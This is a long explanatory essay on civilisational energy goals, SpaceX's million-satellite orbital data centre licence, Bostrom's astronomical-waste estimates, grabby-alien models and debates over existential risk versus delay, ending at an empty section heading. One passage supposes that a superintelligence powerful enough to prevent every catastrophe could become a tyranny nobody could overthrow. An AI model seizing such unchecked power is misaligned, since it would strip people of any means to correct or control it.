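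One defence of energy as a goal is that pleasure, the obvious alternative, has its own problems, while a physical quantity such as power at least doesn't depend on how people feel. Verdon objects to the version of utilitarianism that he attributes to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says a society that maximised pleasure might end up "wireheading", with everyone in a blissful simulation and nobody doing anything productive.

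That objection works only against people who think pleasure is all that matters, and many who care about welfare also value knowledge, friendship and achievement. A target in watts is also easier to meet pointlessly, since an electric heater in an empty desert raises humanity's rating as much as a hospital that draws the same power. Energy use roughly indicates what a society can do, and in poor countries more of it usually makes life much better, but it stops being a good guide once people pursue it for its own sake.

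### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX wants to run AI on solar power in orbit. On 30 January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Three days after applying, SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a merger that valued the combined business at a reported $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American.

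The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. The licence sets deployment deadlines, although SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual ones. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that the company must have its first satellite working by 25 November 2033 or lose the authorisation. The deadlines run until 2040.

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application. Their objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before SpaceX can dispose of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That figure is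 a poor measure of safety, because satellites cross each other's paths at several kilometres a second. In the worst case, debris from one collision would cause others until low orbits became too dangerous to use. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* notes that this could trap humanity on Earth for decades or even centuries, so a careless early step towards Type II could prevent further progress.

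Musk's numbers come from a memo about the merger. Launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts a year, according to the calculation quoted in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's companies plan to build AI data centres, in space*. He sees a path to adding a terawatt (a trillion watts) a year from Earth. With factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher, he thinks the rate could reach 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*.

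The table compares these rates with the 2×10^13 watts humanity uses now and with the Sun's output of 3.8×10^26 watts. It assumes that no satellite ever wears out.

| Power added each year | Share of humanity's present use | Years to match the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 0.5% | 4×10^15 |
| 1 terawatt | 5% | 4×10^14 |
| 1,000 terawatts, launched from the Moon | 5,000% | 4×10^11 |

Adding a terawatt of capacity each year, it would take more than 25,000 times the present age of the universe to match the Sun's output. The lunar scheme would add 1,000 terawatts a year and reach Sagan's Type I threshold in about ten years. Musk says it could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power", but at that rate even 1 per cent would take nearly 4 billion years.

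Satellites wear out. If each lasted five years and a terawatt were added every year, the total would level off at 5 terawatts, a quarter of humanity's present power use. Reaching Type II would require the rate of construction to keep growing, probably through machines in space that build more machines. Growth of 10 per cent a year from 100 gigawatts would match the Sun's output in about 375 years. The satellites SpaceX has permission to launch would not test whether such growth could continue.

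The approved constellation is far smaller. According to New Atlas, each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts of electricity at its peak, so a million would produce at most 250 gigawatts. That is a little over 1 per cent of humanity's power use and less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output. It would raise humanity's rating by about 0.0005.

Even 100 gigawatts a year would be very hard to reach. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that this would take thousands of launches a year. By March 2026 the company had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total, and it would need to launch 135 times that much every year. It hoped to begin deploying the satellites as early as 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that the company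 also warned investors that orbital computing relies on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning does not show that SpaceX expects to fail. Musk has a personal incentive to succeed. Arise News reports that one of his share awards depends partly on running 100 terawatts of computing in space, about five times the power humanity uses now.

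Experts disagree about whether Type II is worth aiming for. Musk has said that "any self-respecting civilization" should reach it, but that remark offers little argument for it. The astronomer Jason Wright told Prisco that the goal is neither realistic nor desirable, because capturing all the Sun's power would take more material than the whole asteroid belt contains and could make Earth less habitable. The planetary physicist Philip Metzger also thinks that using all of a planet's energy would destroy it, but he concludes that industry should move into space. He argued in 2012 that factories on the Moon could start a solar-system-wide civilisation within 20 to 70 years, for about a third of NASA's budget.

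SpaceX gives investors two main reasons for its plans, and in both, energy is a means to an end. AI needs more electricity than power grids on Earth can easily supply, and a species confined to one planet could die out in a single disaster. The second reason supports settling other worlds much more than building orbital data centres, which would depend on people and factories on Earth and could not replace them. A refuge would also need far less power than a star produces, as the Golden Age scenario of Haqq-Misra and colleagues illustrates.

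## How much is lost for each year that space settlement is delayed?

If humanity eventually settles other stars, each year of delay leaves people one year less to use them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that even on the most cautious assumptions, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But the future could contain so many lives that a year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of them.

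### Bostrom's count of missing lives

Bostrom multiplies the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, by the number of people each star could support. He does the calculation once for minds that run on computers and once for biological humans.

| Step | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
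| Capacity of each star | 10^42 operations per second | 10^10 people |
| Computing power per mind | 10^17 operations per second | not needed |
| Lives at any one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3×10^28 | 3×10^13 |

The last step assumes that a life lasts a century, so the number of people alive at once is also the number of lives lost per century of delay. Dividing by the roughly 3×10^9 seconds in a century gives the loss per second, which Bostrom rounds to "about 10^29" and "over 10^13" lives.

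The most speculative input is the figure of 10^42 operations per second, which comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury on vast computers powered by starlight. It assumes an advanced form of nanotechnology that nobody has built, though it does not seem to break any physical law. The Sun's output would supply about 4×10^-16 joules for each operation, more than 100,000 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. The figure of 10^17 operations per second for a brain is at the high end of the estimates Bostrom cites, and a lower estimate would mean more lives. The calculation also assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, and if that is wrong, the computers would contain no lives.

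The biological estimate requires much less energy. At today's average energy use per person, the 10^10 people around each star would need about 2.4×10^13 watts, far below Type I. All 10^23 people together would use 2.4×10^26 watts. This is less than the Sun emits, so one Type II civilisation would have enough energy for the whole population that Bostrom spreads over ten trillion stars. The harder assumption is that people could reach all those stars and find or build somewhere to live.

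Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10^46 lives per century, a hundred million times Bostrom's higher figure, based on how fast the supercluster's entropy increases. Bostrom did not use this estimate because he wanted a lower bound, and Ćirković's method assumed that a civilisation could have used all the lost order.

These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10^23, but Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge. If his biological estimate were ten billion times too high, about 3,000 lives would still be lost for each second of delay, or nearly 100 billion a year. This is more than ten times the number of people now alive.

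The ethical assumptions matter more. Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life in a billion years counts as much as one now. He notes that many views besides utilitarianism at least roughly meet these conditions. On the person-affecting view, however, the missing lives are not a loss.

### What share of the future does a year cost?

Nobody could be living around those distant stars today, however fast technology had advanced. A year's delay shifts the whole settlement of space a year later, so settlers have one year less at each star before it burns out. The share of the total that they lose is

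(stars × people per star × 1 year) / (stars × people per star × usable years) = 1 / usable years

As a share of the total, the loss doesn't depend on the number of stars or the number of people per star, so calculating it requires none of Bostrom's speculative inputs. The Sun should shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a year's delay wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. For the smallest stars, which burn for trillions of years, the share is less than one part in a trillion.

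Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the space between clusters of galaxies is expanding faster and faster. Light sent from Earth today would never reach a galaxy that is far enough away. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region that humanity could still influence the *affectable universe*. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), he calculates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

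Relative to the galaxies, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which amounts to about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. In *The precipice* (2020), he concedes that such losses might seem to call for a "grand strategy of haste", but rejects this because the share is so small. The losses become serious only after extremely long delays.

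| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our own group |

Slower spacecraft would hardly change these percentages. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume, but it would lose about the same share of that volume each year.

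The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reports Paul Christiano's rougher 2013 argument. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if natural processes were now destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. This is only a rule of thumb, but it is within a factor of about two of Ord's result and also covers kinds of decay that Ord did not calculate.

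Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough, there might be no limit to how many galaxies humanity could reach. If it grew stronger, expansion could tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving much less time to use them. Ord reports that measurements fit a constant density to within about 10 per cent but do not yet exclude the alternatives.

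The shares lost would also be larger for anyone with a pure time preference, who values benefits less simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a year's delay would lose about 1 per cent of the value of settlement. But settlement itself would matter much less, because lives that began 1,000 years from now would count for only about 1/21,000 as much as lives today.

### Other civilisations might take what we leave

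The calculation so far assumes that the galaxies stay empty until humans arrive. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that they will not. They start from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early.

If intelligent life has to pass through n very unlikely "hard steps", such as the origin of life, the chance that a planet has completed them all rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. Many stars will far outlive the Sun, so most advanced life should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

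One proposed explanation for humanity's early arrival is a deadline set by "grabby" civilisations, which spread quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. In this account, they eventually fill the universe, so any species that sees no other civilisations in the sky must have appeared before that happened.

The model needs three numbers:

- **The number of hard steps.** The timing of events in Earth's history suggests roughly 3 to 9, and the team uses 6 as its middle estimate.
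- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** The team treats humanity's date as typical of the dates at which they begin.
- **How fast they spread.** If they spread slowly, we would probably see some of them in the sky. If they spread at close to the speed of light, most of those near enough to see would already have reached us. Since we see none, the team infers that they probably move at more than about a third of the speed of light.

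With these numbers, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. If our descendants became grabby, they would meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. That is far less than 1 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe.

Competition would increase the loss from delay. When two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed, a one-year delay by one of them moves their eventual border by half the distance it could have covered in that year. If they were due to meet in T years, the late starter loses 1/(2T) of its radius and therefore about 3/(2T) of its volume. That is one part in 130 million for a meeting in 200 million years, and one part in 1.3 billion for a meeting in 2 billion years. These shares are 4 to 40 times Ord's figure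 but still tiny, and they are probably too high, because the calculation puts rivals in every direction as close as the nearest one.

A galaxy that aliens settle is not necessarily wasted, either. On the total view their lives count as much as ours, so if those lives go well, humanity's delay might reduce total value by much less than the number of lost galaxies suggests. In the blog post *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson concludes that not all future value depends on humanity, but that humans can affect how their descendants live for roughly the next billion years and what they contribute to the mix of civilisations after that.

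All this rests on a model fitted to very little evidence, and the date of humanity's appearance is a single data point. If planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, perhaps because of stellar flares, humanity may not be early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life needs conditions much like Earth's. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the possibility that machines could spread without visibly changing galaxies, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes were subtle, we could not infer from the sky how fast such civilisations spread.

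Astronomers might one day settle the matter by detecting an expanding civilisation. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting would mean some limit on humanity's own expansion.

### Would it be better to save the energy?

The starlight now going to waste might be worth very little compared with what the same energy could do later. According to *Landauer's principle*, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information depends on the temperature T of the surroundings:

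energy per bit = k_B T ln 2

The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calculates that the temperature will level off at about 2.7×10^-30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. A civilisation that used Earth's mass as fuel at that point could do more computing than one that burned the entire observable universe now. Computers can avoid most erasures by running reversible programs, but they must still erase bits when they correct errors.

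Sandberg and colleagues use this to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have spread early to secure matter and then gone dormant until the universe cools. They call this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

If they are right, a civilisation loses almost nothing by starting to use energy late. Stars turn only about 0.07 per cent of their mass into light over their lifetimes, and the Sun loses about one part in 15 trillion of its mass each year. That loss would hardly matter to a civilisation that could convert the rest of the mass into energy. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so starlight might be a minor source of energy anyway. But galaxies would still move out of reach, so even a civilisation that planned to sleep would have a reason to expand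 first.

The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues think a working temperature of about 10^-8 kelvin is more realistic, which would reduce the gain to a factor of about 300 million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that for now waiting brings no gain. Erasing information creates entropy, which Sandberg and colleagues assumed must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium, such as hot objects near cold ones. An engine running between the two can power the erasure and put the entropy into the cold object. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of information, whatever the temperature of the sky.

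In their model, a civilisation gains by waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. At that point only the background radiation would be left to absorb entropy, and a colder background would be better. Until then, the prospect of a colder universe is another reason to take control of matter.

The rebuttal's physics looks stronger, because Sandberg and colleagues left out a place to put entropy that plainly exists. However, Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides treat the background radiation as an unlimited store for heat, which may be wrong in an expanding universe. The rebuttal gives civilisations less reason to sit idle, but it does not much increase the loss from a single year's delay, because stars still take billions of years to burn their fuel.

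### When the share matters more than the number

Someone who accepts the total view might object that the loss of 10^29 lives is just as bad however many other lives remain possible. That is correct when the alternative is a benefit of fixed size. Suppose a donor could either save 1,000 people today or bring the settlement of space forward by one second, with no other effects. Even on Bostrom's lower estimate, the earlier settlement would be better by a factor of more than ten billion. Some people will take that conclusion as a reason to doubt the total view, but it follows from his assumptions.

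The share lost matters when the alternative would also change the whole future. Suppose engineers spent an extra year improving their spacecraft before the first launch. The volume humanity could reach grows with the cube of its travel speed, so a speed increase of one part in 15 billion would make up for the galaxies lost in that year. Ord makes the same comparison with quality. A year of preparation would be worth the wait if it improved what people achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. The enormous number of possible lives multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it doesn't favour either. Bostrom applied this reasoning to humanity's chance of surviving long enough to settle space at all, and concluded that safety matters more than speed.

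## Why might a small cut in extinction risk outweigh a very long delay?

Humanity would lose its whole future to extinction, but only a tiny share of a long future to a year's delay. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This assumes that humanity will last about a billion years if it survives the present dangers. If every later century is as dangerous as some people believe this one to be, the same cut is worth a delay of only about five years.

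### The ten-million-year trade

Suppose that humanity survives with probability p, and that its future then lasts T years, each of value v. The expected value of the future is p × v × T. A delay of D years leaves only T − D years to use, because the stars burn out on the same date either way. If the delay also raises the chance of survival by Δp, it breaks even when

(p + Δp) × v × (T − D) = p × v × T

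which gives

D = T × Δp / (p + Δp)

For a small Δp, this is close to T × Δp / p. If T is a billion years and the chance of survival rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the break-even delay is nearly 20 million years. If the chance rises from 99 to 100 per cent, the delay is 10 million years. That is the minimum for a one-point gain, because p + Δp cannot exceed 1, so Bostrom could write "over 10 million years" without saying how likely survival was.

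The value v cancels out, so the trade does not depend on how many people each star could support. The calculation also assigns no value to the years of delay, although people would still be living on Earth. In that respect, it understates how long a delay would be worth accepting.

A ten-year delay is worth it if it improves the chance of survival by more than about one in 100 million. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* similarly compares a decade's delay, which might lose a billionth of all attainable value, with a 0.1 per cent existential risk, which loses a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much. Bostrom went slightly too far when he wrote that even "the slightest effect" on survival outweighs any effect on timing, since an improvement of one in a trillion would not justify waiting ten years. But a policy that delayed a dangerous technology for a decade would probably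 raise or lower the risk by far more than one in 100 million.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom defended a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Even without space settlement, there would be 10^16 future lives of a century each if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years. Cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

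Maxipok ranks actions only by how likely they make humanity to avoid catastrophe, not by how good the future is after that. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The government would therefore lower the future's expected value from 99 to 95 per cent of its full value, but under maxipok, creating it is still the better choice.

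The rule would work if every likely future were either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a permanent dictatorship could make the future almost anything from terrible to excellent. They also think that decisions made this century, especially about AI, could become permanent. Delay might be worthwhile even if it did not affect survival, because people would have longer to think before making those decisions. But a delay that required heavy-handed global control could do more harm than good, because that control could become permanent too.

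### Counting later lives in full

Bostrom's trade gives the last year of the future as much weight as the first. Under a pure time preference that discounts the future at a rate δ per year, 1/δ takes the place of T:

D ≈ Δp / (p × δ)

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival outweighs a delay of only one or two years, instead of 10 million or more. Bostrom wrote that some discounting would leave his conclusion intact, but the rate has to be very low. Even a rate of one in a million per year cuts the justifiable delay to about 10,000 years.

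Utilitarians usually reject pure time preference, which is giving less weight to a benefit or harm only because it comes later. Its consequences are hard to accept. Suppose somebody buries a poison that will kill 100 people in 500 years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, those deaths together count for less than one death today. Economists have other reasons to discount future money, such as expecting people to be richer and need it less, but these do not make a later death matter less. The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a good reason to discount, but the rate should then be based on the actual risk of extinction.

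The case for this trade also depends on the total view. In 2003 Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, on the assumption that nobody then alive would live to see space settled. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth 2.4 billion years of life, as much as saving 60 million people. Bostrom thought that extinction would then be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease, and that preventing it would not automatically take priority over addressing them.

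Speed becomes more important if people alive today might live to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as medicine that halts ageing, below about 1 per cent. People who benefited might live for billions of subjective years, but they would first have to avoid both extinction and dying of old age before the technology arrived. Someone with a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh the two risks against each other, a problem Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper.

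### The risks of waiting

Humanity could not safely wait 10 million years. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe, from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of escaping every such catastrophe for 100,000 centuries would be e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000.

This matters when the delayed technology would have ended the danger. If h is the yearly risk that a delay prolongs, the break-even delay becomes roughly

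D ≈ (Δp / p) / (h + 1/T)

If natural risks are the only ones, h is one in a million per year, which is a thousand times as large as 1/T. A one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival then justifies a delay of up to about 10,000 years. If h were 0.1 per cent per year, the same gain would justify only about ten years. Waiting is therefore harmful mainly because of the added danger, and the wasted starlight matters very little.

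Delay increases some risks but not others. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a condition that makes it possible. Building the first superintelligence is a *transition risk*, which people face when they take that step, however long they wait first. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, credits the distinction to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Waiting to build superintelligence gives people more time to prepare for the transition, but it also prolongs the risk of nuclear war if superintelligence would have prevented one.

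The argument also requires that people can lower the risk. The best evidence that they can comes from asteroids, because astronomers can find dangerous ones decades ahead. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that the asteroid searches of the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation. They also suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. That probability is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a reduction in risk of that size would be worth a delay of 10,000 years under Bostrom's trade-off.

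Mathers (2025) started an online discussion of this problem with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. The economist Philip Trammell replied that donors can always choose asteroid monitoring, whatever they think of other projects. Others answered that most people who prioritize the long-term future focus on AI, where the effects of spending are much harder to predict. It is just as hard to predict how much safer AI would become during a delay.

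### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that humanity has a long future. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts the total view and rejects pure time preference for the sake of argument. He concludes that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should expect to gain from making this century safer.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

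v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth as much as four centuries like the present one if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

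fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 or 2 per cent. Eliminating it is worth only one century, because the next century is just as dangerous.

Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 19 per cent removes a twentieth of it (f = 1/20), which is worth five years of civilisation at its present value. Bostrom's figure for a cut of one percentage point was at least two million times as large.

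Thorstad's result changes little if the safety measures last. If the risk starts at 20 per cent per century, cutting it by 10 per cent in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century. Even a 90 per cent cut is worth only 45 centuries.

The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a one-point cut from 20 per cent is worth 25 years at today's value. If it grows with the cube of that number, as might happen if settlers spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 3,000 years. Growth could also be much faster. A commenter on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that later centuries could easily be a billion times as valuable as this one. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues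 that humanity might create immense value quickly, even if it was going to die out fairly soon.

Those replies help someone who is choosing between reducing extinction risk and fighting poverty. They do not restore the case for accepting a ten-million-year delay to cut extinction risk by one percentage point, because a more valuable future also means losing more with each year of delay. If risk stays at 20 per cent a century and a delay postpones all of the growth, that cut still justifies a delay of only five or six years.

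Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects to Bostrom's 2013 calculation. Even a 10^-8 chance of surviving another billion years requires an average risk below two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that several writers estimate for this century. Bostrom's change in risk looks tiny only because he states it for the whole billion years, most of which people today can hardly influence. Thorstad considers Bostrom's claim misleading, though he concedes that it is not strictly false.

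Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent. In one of their estimates, this costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. They left out other causes of extinction, which could kill the people the spending had saved. Thorstad calculates that a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century would raise the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1 per cent, the original estimate hardly changes.

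### A time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now but low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

The table shows how much this would change the value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point. It uses Thorstad's formula and expresses the answer in years of civilisation at its present value. It assumes a risk of 20 per cent per century while the danger lasts.

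| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 years | 18 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 800 years | 140 years | 19 years | 5 years |
| 0.01% | 8,000 years | 1,300 years | 150 years | 5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 million years | 1.3 million years | 140,000 years | 180 years |

The last row corresponds to an average of a billion years of safety. If the danger ended with this century, the figure in that row would be 10 million years, the same as Bostrom's. Bostrom and Thorstad therefore disagree about how soon the danger will end and how safe humanity will be afterwards. The 0.01 per cent row matches Ord's estimate of natural risk, so reaching the lower risk in the last row would also require protection from natural threats.

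Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, a world government might do more to prevent extinction because it would have more people to protect. But it would have less than seven times as many as China or India, which each have over 15 per cent of the world's people, and only 20 times as many as a country with 5 per cent. On this reasoning, unity would make even the smaller country's motive to reduce risk at most 20 times as strong, while the last two rows of the table require risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 or more. Thorstad also doubts the argument that richer societies will spend enough on safety to make the risk fall.

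Space settlement would help against asteroids, but Ord's estimate of natural risk is much smaller than his estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century. An engineered virus or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. The distances between stars might eventually protect some settlements, but if that took 5,000 years, a 20 per cent extinction risk per century would leave about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving until then.

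Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger. A well-intentioned superintelligence might control all the other risks, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 to 10 per cent chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. This is a serious gap, because many of the people Thorstad is answering think that AI causes much of the present danger and could also end it. But a system powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe could itself become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

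History provides some support for the time of perils, the idea that existential risk is high now but will later fall. Humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible if the risk had always been 20 per cent per century. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high now therefore already believes it has risen sharply. A commenter on Thorstad's post argues that a later fall would be no more surprising than permanently high risk. Another replies that risk might keep rising with technology, or fluctuate, and that history is a poor guide to dangers from new technology.

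Uncertainty about the risk also makes a long future more likely than a single average rate would suggest. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which implies an average future of 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high, and a rate of 0.01 per cent implies 10,000 years. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, three times as long as the average of the two rates implies.

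Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, therefore argues that a small chance of a very long future is enough. Suppose someone gives a probability c to a billion years of safety after this century, and otherwise expects a risk of 20 per cent per century for ever. A one-point cut in this century's risk is then worth roughly

10 million × c + 5 years

With c at 1 per cent this is about 100,000 years, and with c at one in a million it is 15.

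Thorstad replied in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that even a 1 per cent probability for the time of perils needs an argument, because the hypothesis combines several claims: risk is very high today, it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He added that people can invent any number of futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he might give a probability below 10^-100. Chappell answered that the time of perils is far more credible than the carol example, and that he had used 1 per cent only to show how expected value works.

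Thorstad is right that c needs evidence, and an estimate that relies on several doubtful claims has to multiply their probabilities. But to bring the trade down to 15 years, someone would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure that no such future is coming, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about events centuries away.

### Can a tiny chance of a vast future decide everything?

Some people accept these calculations but think the same reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. *Fanaticism* is the view that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater one. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues a story by Bostrom that makes the view look absurd. A stranger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is even a one in a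 quadrillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 1,000 happy days, so he should apparently hand over the wallet.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the chance of improving the long-term future is not so small. People wear bicycle helmets even though the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is only about one in a million. They put the chance that $1 billion of AI spending would improve the long-term future at ten times that. Some philosophers would ignore outcomes below a certain probability, but the thresholds they propose range from about 10^-5 down to 5 × 10^-16, all far smaller than a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk.

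Thorstad answers that other probabilities matter besides the chance that the spending makes a difference. If its benefit also depends on four independent claims about the future or about ethics, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the combined probability falls from 10^-5 to 10^-17, which is below the lowest of those thresholds.

Rejecting fanaticism also causes problems. Suppose someone can save a million lives for certain, or swap this for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a thousand times as many. The swap looks sensible, and so does each further swap on similar terms. But after 20,000 swaps, the chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. *Puzzles for Some* explains a result by the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, who show that any theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It is so timid that it rules out one of the swaps, so reckless that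 it recommends the final gamble, or it implies that a series of improvements can fail to lead to something better.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how valuable any future can be, and this weakens the case for haste more than the case for safety. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of 100 billion happy, free people at peace, and think it intuitively wrong to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of anything better. If such a world is already close to the limit, settling more galaxies adds little value, so delaying it loses little, but extinction still loses nearly everything.

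Ignoring very small probabilities does not help the argument for haste. Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses trillions of potential lives depends on the same vast future as his argument for safety. Anyone who thinks that future too unlikely to consider has to judge speed by how it affects people in the next few generations.

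## Does bringing progress forward help if humanity eventually ends?

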